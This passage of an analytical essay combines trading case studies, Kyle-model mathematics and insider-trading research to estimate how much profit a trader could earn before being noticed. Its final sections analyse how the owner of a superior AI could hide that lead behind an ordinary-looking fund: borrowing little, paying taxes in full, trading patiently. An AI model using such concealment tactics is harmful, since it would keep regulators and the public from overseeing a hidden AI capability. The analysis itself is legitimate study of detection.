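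Jane Street wants to see the complaint that it believes led SEBI to set up a new team soon afterwards. It has also asked for messages between SEBI and the NSE and complete trading records. SEBI gave it the records without the names of the firms on the other side of its trades, according to Business Standard's *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (2026).

The appeal concerns these documents, not the July 2025 order. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reported that SEBI's lawyer called the requests "absurd" and accused the firm of delaying the case. He said the firm still hadn't replied to the order. The tribunal finished hearing arguments on October 21, 2026, and put off its decision, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

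Jane Street deposited the money, which lifted the ban, but as of October the firm hadn't resumed trading in India. SEBI was still investigating, more than two years after the press reports. A regulator can therefore stop a strategy long before proving it illegal, and a trader whose methods were legal could lose that market for just as long.

### A fund that everyone could see

The reasoning behind the hedge fund Situational Awareness was public. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read essay of the same name in 2024 about how fast AI would advance, and used its argument to choose the fund's investments. Because people ran the fund, its record shows how well they anticipated AI progress rather than how well an AI can trade.

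The fund reportedly began with about $225 million, and for two years its foresight looked extraordinary. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year. Those figures imply a gain of 439% in the first half of the year, so $100 invested on January 1 was worth $539 at the end of June and about $189 at the end of September.

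Hedgeweek notes that these results don't include October, when AI shares fell again. They also don't show how much of the profit came from skill, because most of the fund's investments depended on AI spending continuing to rise quickly.

### How big was it?

Roytburg (2026) reported in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the fund had $45 billion in capital at its height. It had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital to bet on AI. The same article reports that the fund lost 67% in July and had $10 billion left, but a 67% loss on $45 billion would leave about $15 billion.

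A fund that has $10 billion after losing 67% started with about $30 billion, unless clients moved a lot of money in or out. If it had started with $45 billion of capital, it would have had about $15 billion left. If $45 billion was instead the total value of its positions, including those bought with borrowed money, its own capital would have been much smaller. At three to four borrowed dollars for each of its own, it would have had only $9 billion to $11 billion of capital, and less than $4 billion would have been left after the loss.

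The leverage figure probably applies to only part of the fund. Shares in memory-chip makers and other AI companies had fallen by around 30%, so a fund with four dollars of such shares for each dollar of capital would have lost everything. A 67% loss implies a little over two dollars of shares per dollar of capital, or somewhat less given the discount at which the fund later sold them. The losses therefore fit best with about $30 billion of capital and $55 billion to $65 billion of positions. The $45 billion may have been a brief peak, or it may have included money that the other figures leave out.

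The fund's public filings can't settle the question. The quarterly Form 13F leaves out short positions and private investments such as the fund's stake in Anthropic. It also lists options at the value of the shares they cover. An option on $1 billion of shares might cost $50 million but add $1 billion to the total. A fund's 13F total can therefore be much larger or much smaller than its capital.

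### Rivals and lenders

In July, other traders worked out what Situational Awareness owned and shorted those holdings because they expected the fund would have to sell, according to Roytburg, citing the Wall Street Journal. The latest filing available to them probably listed the fund's holdings at the end of March, since the June list wasn't due until mid-August. But even an old list was a useful guide, because the fund made large, long-term bets and its founder had made his views public.

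Its lenders then made the problem worse. Suppose a fund has $10 of its own money and $30 of debt, and holds $40 of shares. If the shares fall 10%, the holding is worth $36 and the fund's own money falls to $6. To restore the original ratio of $4 of shares to each $1 of its own money, the fund has to sell $12 of shares, a third of what it still holds. The sales push prices down, which may force it to sell again. Anyone who has shorted the same shares profits from each round of selling.

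By July 29 Aschenbrenner was trying to sell whatever he could, including $3.5 billion of the Anthropic stake. The Anthropic sale fell through. Before the market opened on July 30, Citadel bought most of the fund's listed shares for more than 10% below their market price, and the fund repaid its lenders.

One would expect price impact to produce a discount of roughly that size. For shares with volatility of 4% a day, the square-root formula gives an average cost of 10% on an order equal to about 14 days' trading volume. That figure is an extrapolation, and a desperate seller has little bargaining power anyway. But the market value of a very large position can be quite different from what its owner could raise by selling it.

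The known official inquiries came after the losses. On August 24, *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) reported that the SEC had demanded information from major banks about the fund's trading. Hedgeweek's *Fed and BoE tighten scrutiny of banks’ trading-firm exposures* listed Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America among them, and the SEC also wanted the fund's communications with its lenders. JPMorgan has since stopped lending to the fund.

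Situational Awareness responded that regulators could be expected to look closely at funds with large returns or dramatic losses. That may be true, but the fund had gained 439% in six months without any inquiry becoming public. The SEC doesn't announce most of its inquiries, so it may have been asking questions earlier. An inquiry doesn't mean that anyone at the fund did something wrong.

### Jane Street's $15 billion month

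The same fall in AI shares brought to light a loss at Jane Street, which had invested in the hedge fund Situational Awareness. Jane Street trades mostly for itself, so it doesn't have to publish monthly results. But in August 2026 it was seeking billions of dollars in new loans and had to tell investors how the fund's troubles had affected it. The Financial Times found out and reported that Jane Street had lost about $15 billion in July.

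July was Jane Street's first losing month in about a decade, according to Doherty and colleagues. If the firm's monthly results had followed a bell curve, one loss in 120 months would imply a Sharpe ratio of about 8. But the July loss was about four and a half times the firm's average monthly revenue in 2025, and a loss that large would practically never occur under that bell curve. Anyone judging Jane Street by its record up to June would have underestimated the risks it was taking.

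The loss also drew in regulators who had little to do with market abuse. Hedgeweek reports that the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England asked banks how much they could lose if Jane Street, Citadel Securities or similar firms got into trouble. They were especially interested in how the banks tracked positions that change during the day. If banks respond by watching these firms more closely, they will see more of the firms' profits as well as their losses.

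A trader who borrows heavily can therefore keep its results from the public for years, but not from its lenders. Borrowing less would give it more privacy but slow its growth.

### Renaissance's taxes

Renaissance was famous, and its Medallion fund was known to be successful, long before the firm's tax dispute became public. The dispute revealed much more about how the fund borrowed and how much it had made.

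From around 2000, Medallion did much of its trading through contracts called basket options with Deutsche Bank and Barclays. Suppose the fund paid $10 for such an option and the bank added $90. The bank then held $100 of shares in an account in its own name, but Renaissance chose the trades by computer. When the option ended, Medallion received the account's profit. If the account lost money, the fund could lose only its $10.

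Medallion kept each option for more than a year and reported the payoff as a long-term gain, even though its computers might have bought and sold the underlying shares within minutes. For most of this period, the top US federal tax rate was 15% on long-term gains and 35% on short-term ones. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) argued that Medallion was really trading the shares itself and owed the higher rate.

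In July 2014, a US Senate subcommittee published its own investigation. It estimated that Renaissance had made roughly $34 billion through these options and avoided about $6.8 billion in tax. The tax estimate is $34 billion multiplied by the 20-point difference between the two rates. Renaissance replied that the options were legal and that it used them because they offered more leverage and limited its losses. In 2021 its executives settled with the IRS. Press reports put the cost at up to $7 billion, including interest and penalties.

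The contracts had been running for about a decade before the IRS challenged them, and about 14 years before the Senate published its figures. Officials were interested in how Medallion classified its profits, not in how it earned so much. If the fund had paid the higher tax rate, there would have been no dispute and probably no Senate investigation.

Paying tax reveals a profit to the IRS, but US law generally requires the agency to keep tax returns confidential. Its auditors check whether people have paid what they owe, so they have little to dispute when a trader reports an enormous short-term gain and pays the tax in full. Someone determined to stay unnoticed might reasonably pay the extra tax to keep the profit private.

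### Madoff's invented profits

Bernard Madoff told his clients he was earning them about 10% a year with hardly a losing month. He was actually running a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones. When it collapsed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which didn't exist.

Madoff invented his returns, but they looked much like those a superior trader might really earn. Harry Markopolos, who worked for another investment firm, counted only seven losing months in 174, or about one in 25. A fund with a Sharpe ratio of 6 would have a losing month about as often. Thousands of clients and many professional investors could see Madoff's returns, and some must have wondered how he did it.

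Markopolos became suspicious around 1999, when his employer asked him to design a product that could match Madoff's returns. Madoff claimed to buy shares in large companies and put options to limit his losses, and to pay for the puts by selling calls. That portfolio should still do worse when shares fall, but Madoff's results barely followed the market.

Markopolos also compared Madoff's claimed strategy with the size of the market, and found that the exchange didn't have enough of the relevant options to protect as much money as Madoff managed. The same check would be useful against someone who really was trading, because if their profits are too large for the strategy they describe, either the profits or the description must be false.

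Markopolos took his doubts to the SEC in 2000 and returned several times with more detail. In 2001, Barron's and a hedge fund trade publication also questioned Madoff's returns. The SEC's inspector general later found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992. The inspector general also found that the agency had examined or investigated him several times but never checked with an outside party that his trades had taken place. The clearing house's share ownership records could have shown that he held almost none of the shares he claimed.

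Some SEC staff suspected Madoff of a different offense, front-running, which means using knowledge of customers' orders to trade ahead of them. The theory was reasonable because he also ran a large market-making business, but it depended on the profits being real.

Markopolos's warnings look more convincing now than they did then. The SEC receives thousands of complaints, many from people who have misunderstood something or want to hurt a competitor, and Markopolos's firm did compete with Madoff. But the agency had a detailed explanation of why the returns were impossible and didn't make the simple check that would have confirmed it.

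In the end, the financial crisis exposed Madoff. Clients asked for about $7 billion back, and he didn't have it. He confessed to his sons, who told the authorities. These withdrawals wouldn't have exposed a trader with real profits, who could have paid the clients and carried on.

### Who noticed, and who acted

Rivals were often the first to notice. Jane Street suspected Millennium because its own profits had fallen, Bansal says he saw odd prices on expiry days, and Markopolos tried to copy Madoff and couldn't. All of them had money at stake and knew the market well. But official action didn't follow quickly. Markopolos complained for eight years without success, and the traders who spotted Situational Awareness's weakness had a strong incentive to profit from it quietly instead of telling a regulator.

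Routine surveillance is not known to have made the first discovery in any of these cases. The closest is SEBI's work in December 2024, but by then SEBI had been looking at Jane Street for eight months. Officials were much more effective once someone had given them a name. The NSE could reconstruct more than two years of Jane Street's profits, and the Senate's investigators could get Renaissance's contracts from its banks.

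Large profits mostly became public when the trader needed something from other people. Jane Street wanted a court to protect its strategy in 2024 and investors to lend it money in 2026. Situational Awareness needed its lenders to be patient, and Renaissance wanted a lower tax rate. The owner of a superior AI could avoid some of these situations by borrowing little, paying its taxes in full and staying out of court. It might also need fewer traders, so fewer people could take its strategy to a competitor, although the people who run the AI still could.

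These cases can't show how often large profits stay hidden, because nobody can study the traders who were never discovered. If 20 firms had each found a strategy as good as Jane Street's in India, and lawsuits or tax disputes had exposed four, the public would know only about those four and might conclude that such secrets always come out within a few years. The cases also omit inquiries that ended without publicity. A prime broker might question a client about its results and accept the answer, or a regulator might examine a very profitable firm and find nothing wrong, and neither would have any reason to tell the public.

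## How much could be earned without being noticed?

Outsiders can know that a trader is making a fortune without knowing how. The Medallion fund's returns have been famous for decades, but its methods are still secret. Being noticed can therefore mean several things. An outsider might learn that somebody well informed is trading, or who it is. They might also learn that the profits come from skill rather than luck, hidden risk or crime, or that the skill comes from a lead in AI.

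Each discovery takes different evidence. Orders and prices can suggest that somebody well informed is trading. Identifying the trader takes account records, which brokers and regulators have but rivals don't. To establish skill, an observer needs a trading record long enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. The observer also needs to see the trader's positions, in case steady profits hide a risk of ruin, and check where the trader's information came from. Attributing the skill to a lead in AI would take knowledge of the AI itself, or a good argument that no known method could have produced the same forecasts.

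People can make these discoveries in any order. A prime broker knows its client's name from the first day and may suspect within a few years that the client is skilled, without ever learning why. A market maker may be sure that somebody is beating it but never find out who.

Even the presence of an informed trader is hard to see in market data. *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2015) studied activist investors, who buy large stakes in companies to press for changes and later have to disclose their trades. On days when activists bought, the usual measures of informed trading were lower than normal, although the purchases pushed prices up. The activists chose days when shares were easy to buy, and often posted offers to buy and waited for sellers.

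Newer measures are better at detecting informed trading. In *Informed Trading Intensity*, Bogousslavsky, Fos and Muravyev (2024) trained a machine-learning model on trades known to be informed, and its score rises before earnings reports, mergers and other news. *Detecting Informed Trading Risk from Undercutting Activity* (2026) uses public quotes, on the theory that market makers compete less to offer the best price when they fear informed traders. Such tools can help a rival realize that someone is trading on information, but they don't identify the trader.

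### Hiding among noise traders

The standard theory of how an informed trader hides comes from Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). Kyle calls the trader an insider, but the model treats lawful and unlawful informed traders alike, as Çetin points out in *Insider trading with penalties, entropy and quadratic BSDEs* (2023).

In the simplest version, everyone trades once. A share costs *p*₀, and its true value *v* will soon become public. Most people know only that *v* follows a bell curve around *p*₀ with standard deviation σᵥ. The informed trader knows *v* and orders *x* shares. Noise traders' orders add up to a random number *u* with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ. A market maker sees only the total, *x* + *u*, and sets the price to the value it expects given that total.

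Suppose the market maker uses the rule

price = *p*₀ + λ(*x* + *u*)

so that λ is the price impact of each share ordered. The noise traders' orders average zero, so the informed trader expects to pay *p*₀ + λ*x* and to make

profit = *x*(*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*)

This is largest at *x* = (*v* − *p*₀)/2λ, where the trader has pushed the price halfway to the true value. The market maker knows that an informed trader would do this. Its best estimate of *v* rises with the total order at a rate equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the order, so

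λ = (σᵥ²/2λ) / (σᵥ²/4λ² + σᵤ²)

Solving this gives λ = σᵥ/2σᵤ. The trader's profit, averaged over all the values *v* might take, is then

expected profit = σᵥ²/4λ = σᵥσᵤ/2

For the same $50 share, with σᵥ at $2 and σᵤ at 1 million shares, every million shares ordered moves the price by $1. If the true value is $52, the informed trader buys 1 million shares at an expected price of $51 and makes an expected $1 million. If it is $54, the trader buys 2 million at an expected $52 and makes an expected $4 million. If it is $50, the trader doesn't trade. The average profit over all possible true values is $1 million.

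The market maker can't tell much from any single total. When the informed trader buys 1 million shares, there is a 16% chance that noise traders sell more than that, in which case the market maker sees net selling and lowers the price. On average, though, the price reveals half of what the trader knows, in the sense that it halves the variance of the market maker's uncertainty about *v*. The standard deviation drops from $2 to $1.41.

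More noise trading increases the informed trader's profit. If σᵤ doubles, the trader doubles its order, moves the price no further than before and earns twice as much, all of it from noise traders.

In this model, the market maker knows from the start that an informed trader is present, and the noise hides only what that trader knows. Nobody in the model keeps a record of who won last time, so it can't show whether outsiders would work out the trader's identity or recognize its skill. The model also assumes that price impact is proportional to order size, which isn't true of real orders, so the $1 million isn't an estimate for any actual share.

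### Why patience pays

Kyle then lets the informed trader spread its orders over many rounds before the news comes out. As the rounds get shorter, the expected profit rises to σᵥσᵤ, or $2 million in the example, double the single-round figure. One reason is that a trader who buys in stages pays the early prices for its early shares, instead of paying the final price for all of them as it would in a single round.

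By the end, the price has reached the true value and the trader has no private information left to profit from. The information enters the price at a constant rate, so half of the market's uncertainty about the value, measured as variance, is gone by the midpoint. Volatility stays constant throughout, and the price looks like an ordinary random walk to everyone else. At any moment, the informed orders are small compared with the noise orders. Informed orders tend to keep going in the same direction while noise orders cancel out, but this pattern is slow to emerge when trades are anonymous.

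Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Financial Epiplexity*, puts a similar idea in terms of bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A trader starts with a stock of private bits about future prices, and its own trades leak them, because other people learn from the price moves. The paper bounds how much faster the trader's wealth can grow than a benchmark's over the life of a signal:

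total extra growth ≤ κ ln 2 × ∫ max(*g*(*t*) − ℓ(π), 0) d*t*

Here *g* is the flow of useful private bits, π is the trader's share of trading, and ℓ(π) is the rate at which that trading leaks bits. The factor κ, between 0 and 1, accounts for costs and other frictions. The total can't exceed κ ln 2 times the original stock of bits, however the trader behaves.

Noguer i Alonso assumes that the leak grows faster than the trader's share of volume, so a trader who has to buy a given total over a given period leaks least by buying at a steady pace. Suppose the daily leak grows with the square of the share. A trader who makes up 10% of the volume for ten days leaks 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 units, while one who makes up 20% for five days buys just as much but leaks 5 × 0.2² = 0.2 units.

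That conclusion depends on the assumed shape of the leak, and the paper doesn't test it on data. The evidence on real orders fits it poorly, because trading them more slowly hardly seems to reduce their impact.

The paper also shows that an outstanding record requires very little information. With one independent bet a day, a Sharpe ratio of 3 takes at least 0.026 bits of information a day, or about 6.5 bits a year. No single day's orders would look strange, but the yearly results would look strange to anyone able to see them.

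A trader can also be patient only if no one else has the same information. When several traders have it, each hurries to trade before the others. Noguer i Alonso, drawing on earlier models of competing insiders, concludes that if traders had identical models, their trades would make prices reflect their shared information almost immediately, and they would earn next to nothing from it. The owner of an AI lead can therefore trade slowly only for as long as it expects the lead to last. If it thinks rivals will catch up in six months, it has to finish trading by then, and it will probably have to place larger orders than a trader with more time would.

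### Adding the fear of punishment

In Kyle's model, the only drawback of a large order is that the trader gets a worse price. Later models add a regulator. In *The Optimal Enforcement of Insider Trading Regulations*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (1998) assume that investigations cost money and find that investors are best served when the regulator investigates after large volumes or large price moves. The regulator punishes large insider trades as severely as it can and leaves small ones alone. *Insider Trading with Penalties* (Carre, Collin-Dufresne and Gabriel, 2021) notes that under this policy insiders keep their trades just small enough to be safe, so the regulator goes on paying for investigations and never collects a fine.

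Carre and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice because their model gives the regulator a second goal, accurate prices. The efficient penalties in this model deter small trades but let some insiders make large ones and pay the penalty. Insiders trade heavily when the price is badly wrong, and those trades do the most to correct it. A regulator's attitude to a very well-informed trader might depend on how much it values accurate prices compared with protecting everyone else from losses.

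Real insiders seem to respond to risk. *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2024) examines more than 6,500 trades from 530 SEC investigations. Its model predicts that insiders who face more legal risk will trade less and start sooner. A 2014 court ruling, *United States v. Newman*, made it harder to convict people who had received tips secondhand, and the dollar volume they traded then rose by 0.31 standard deviations. While Preet Bharara, known for prosecuting insider traders, was US attorney in Manhattan, a standardized measure of informed traders' share of volume fell by 67% in his district. Trade timing also shifted in the predicted direction, though only the *Newman* result was statistically significant.

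On average, prices had absorbed no more than 40% of the insiders' information by the time the insiders stopped trading. In Kyle's model, prices absorb half of the information in a single round of trading and all of it when trading is continuous. The lower share is what one would expect if insiders hold back.

The chance of an investigation seems to matter more than the size of the fine. *Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk* (Qiao and Xia, 2026) models a regulator that investigates while trading is still going on, and finds that heavier penalties alone don't make up for weaker investigation.

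A lawful trader doesn't risk a fine if it is noticed, but it could still lose its edge, or its access to a market, as happened to Jane Street in India. It might therefore choose to trade less than the most profitable amount. By Kyle's formula, if the market maker's λ stays the same, a trader who orders a fraction *f* of that amount keeps 2*f* − *f*² of the maximum profit, which is 75% at half size and 19% at a tenth. Under the square-root law, it keeps 3*f* − 2*f*^1.5, which is 79% at half size and 24% at a tenth. Trading slightly less gives up little profit because the last shares a trader buys earn almost nothing, but trading far less gives up most of it.

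### How much insider trading goes unpunished?

Researchers have tried to estimate how much insider trading is never discovered. In *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, Patel and Putniņš (2021) gathered 453 prosecuted US cases from 1996 to 2016. They jointly fitted two equations, one for the chance that an announcement attracts insider trading and one for the chance that regulators catch and prosecute it. The first uses factors such as the number of advisers who knew about a merger, and the second uses factors such as the regulator's budget. The resulting estimate depends on assumptions about which factors belong in which equation.

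By one estimate, insider trading takes place before one in five mergers and one in 20 quarterly earnings announcements, and about 15% of it leads to a prosecution. Regulators were more likely to catch it when prices and trading volumes had jumped before the announcement, and when the regulators had more resources. For earnings announcements, the estimated rate had reached 30% by 2016.

*Informed Options Trading prior to Takeover Announcements* (Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam, 2017) looked for signs of insider trading in market data instead. Of 1,859 US takeovers, 467 had unusually heavy trading in the target's options in the 30 days before the announcement. The 5% test used would flag around 93 deals by chance, so chance doesn't explain most of the 467. The researchers checked for news, rumors, activist purchases and other public explanations, and found none for 236 of the 467. The SEC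 had brought insider trading cases over 24 of those 236, about 10%, compared with 8% of all the takeovers. Suspicious options trading apparently made little difference to whether the SEC sued.

These estimates are only a partial guide to a trader whose edge is legal. They measure prosecution, which requires proof, and the SEC may have noticed many traders it couldn't prosecute. A lawful trader will never appear in such figures, however many people know about it. On the other hand, investigators of insider trading can start from an announcement and look back at who bought, whereas a trader who makes thousands of modest forecasts gives them no such date to start from.

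The size of the profit matters even more. The median trader in Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's cases made $95,109 and placed two trades over about two weeks. Earning $10 billion would take roughly 105,000 traders like that. Repeated trading also makes getting caught more likely. If each event carries an independent 15% chance of getting caught, an insider has a 20% chance of getting through ten events and a 4% chance of getting through twenty. The research supports the idea that small amounts of informed trading often escape attention, but it doesn't show that trading that earns billions would.

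### Who would know at each level of profit?

The last two columns of this table are judgements based on the models and past cases, and other people could reasonably fill them in differently. They apply to a lawful trader that files every report the law requires, otherwise keeps quiet, and sustains the profit for about three years. The second column shows what share of all US share trading the trader would account for if all its profit came from US shares. It is calculated using the square-root formula, with 2% volatility, *Y* set to 1, and the same price impact when closing a position as when opening it.

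| Yearly profit | Share of US share trading | Who would probably know | What they could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.04% | Its broker, accountant and tax authority | Who the trader is. They would struggle to separate skill from luck, and would have no reason to think of an AI lead |
| $1 billion | 0.8% | Also its prime brokers, some market makers and rivals, and any regulator that looked | That somebody well informed is trading and, for those with account records, who. Lenders could probably infer skill. An AI lead would be one guess among many |
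| $10 billion | 4% | Most of the finance industry, and probably the press | Who the trader is and, once auditors and lenders had ruled out fraud and hidden risk, that it has skill. An AI lead would be plausible but unproven |
| $50 billion | 11% | Central banks, governments and the general public | That the trader has done something no trading firm has done before. Many would suspect an AI lead, though confirming it would take evidence from inside |
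| $500 billion | 53% | Practically everyone | That ordinary skill can't explain it. An AI lead would be a leading explanation, next to fraud or help from a government |

A better forecaster trades less per dollar earned, because profit rises with the cube of the edge and the best order size with its square. Raising profit a thousandfold, from $10 million to $10 billion, takes only a hundred times as much trading. In the last two rows the formula is well outside the range anyone has tested, and $500 billion is probably more than all traders now win from one another. A trader spread over many markets would have a smaller share of each, but more institutions would see part of its trading.

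The $1 billion row is the hardest to fill in, because how noticeable a profit is depends on the capital used to earn it. A fund that makes $1 billion by earning 10% on $10 billion will surprise nobody. If a fund made $1 billion year after year on $500 million of capital, its lenders would certainly talk about it among themselves, though they would have no obvious reason to tell anyone else.

### Behind an ordinary-looking fund

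An AI lead could probably stay secret longest inside a fund that people already expect to do well. Suppose 100 funds have built outstanding records through ordinary skill, luck or risks that haven't yet gone wrong, and one more has done it with an AI lead. Judging by the records alone, the chance that any particular fund has the AI lead is about 1%. If someone then finds evidence about that fund that is ten times as likely with an AI lead as without one, the chance rises to only about 9%.

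Outsiders would struggle to get even that much evidence. Successful quantitative funds already hire scientists, buy a lot of computing power, use machine learning and refuse to discuss their methods. The fund with the AI lead could do all of this openly and look like its competitors. Investors would welcome the profits. Regulators might examine the fund, but if they found no fraud or manipulation, they would have no legal reason to keep asking why its forecasts were so good.

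Such a fund wouldn't need to hide its profits. At $5 billion a year, it would make $25 billion in five years while earning less each year for its owners than several well-known hedge fund firms earned for their clients in 2024. If it were the only trader with its information, it could also trade patiently. Medallion's owners have found that even a Senate investigation doesn't necessarily reveal how a fund makes its forecasts.

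### What could give the AI away

The AI itself may be much harder to hide than the trading. Building a leading model takes enormous numbers of chips, a lot of electricity and many skilled people, and competing developers watch one another closely. Trading profits would therefore draw more suspicion to a developer already thought to be ahead. If observers put a 30% chance on a developer having an AI lead, evidence that would raise their estimate for an obscure fund from 1% to 9% would raise their estimate for that developer to 81%. A trading arm at a famous AI company could make far less than $10 billion before people connected the profits to its AI.

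A trader may be noticed more for how fast its profits grow than for how large they get. Some well-known firms make $5 billion a year, but they took many years to get there. An account growing at 2% a day could reach that level from $1 million in under two years, which its brokers would never have seen before. Starting with more capital would make the rise less startling, but whoever provided the capital would ask questions too.

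Success in many markets would be another clue. Even Renaissance took years to add shares to the markets it traded well. If a small new firm did well in shares, bonds, currencies and commodities within a year or two, its success would be hard to explain by hiring. Rivals would notice, if only because they would want to recruit whoever was responsible. The people who built the AI would know the true explanation, and some of them would eventually leave.

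The chance of being noticed also depends on what the money is for. An owner who only wanted to be rich could leave the profits in government bonds. One who wanted to compete with the leading AI developers would have to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing, and chip makers, power companies and builders would know who was paying. Even if the trading had gone unnoticed, people would start asking where an unfamiliar company had found the money. A group that already had its AI and needed only a few billion dollars a year to run it would attract far less attention.
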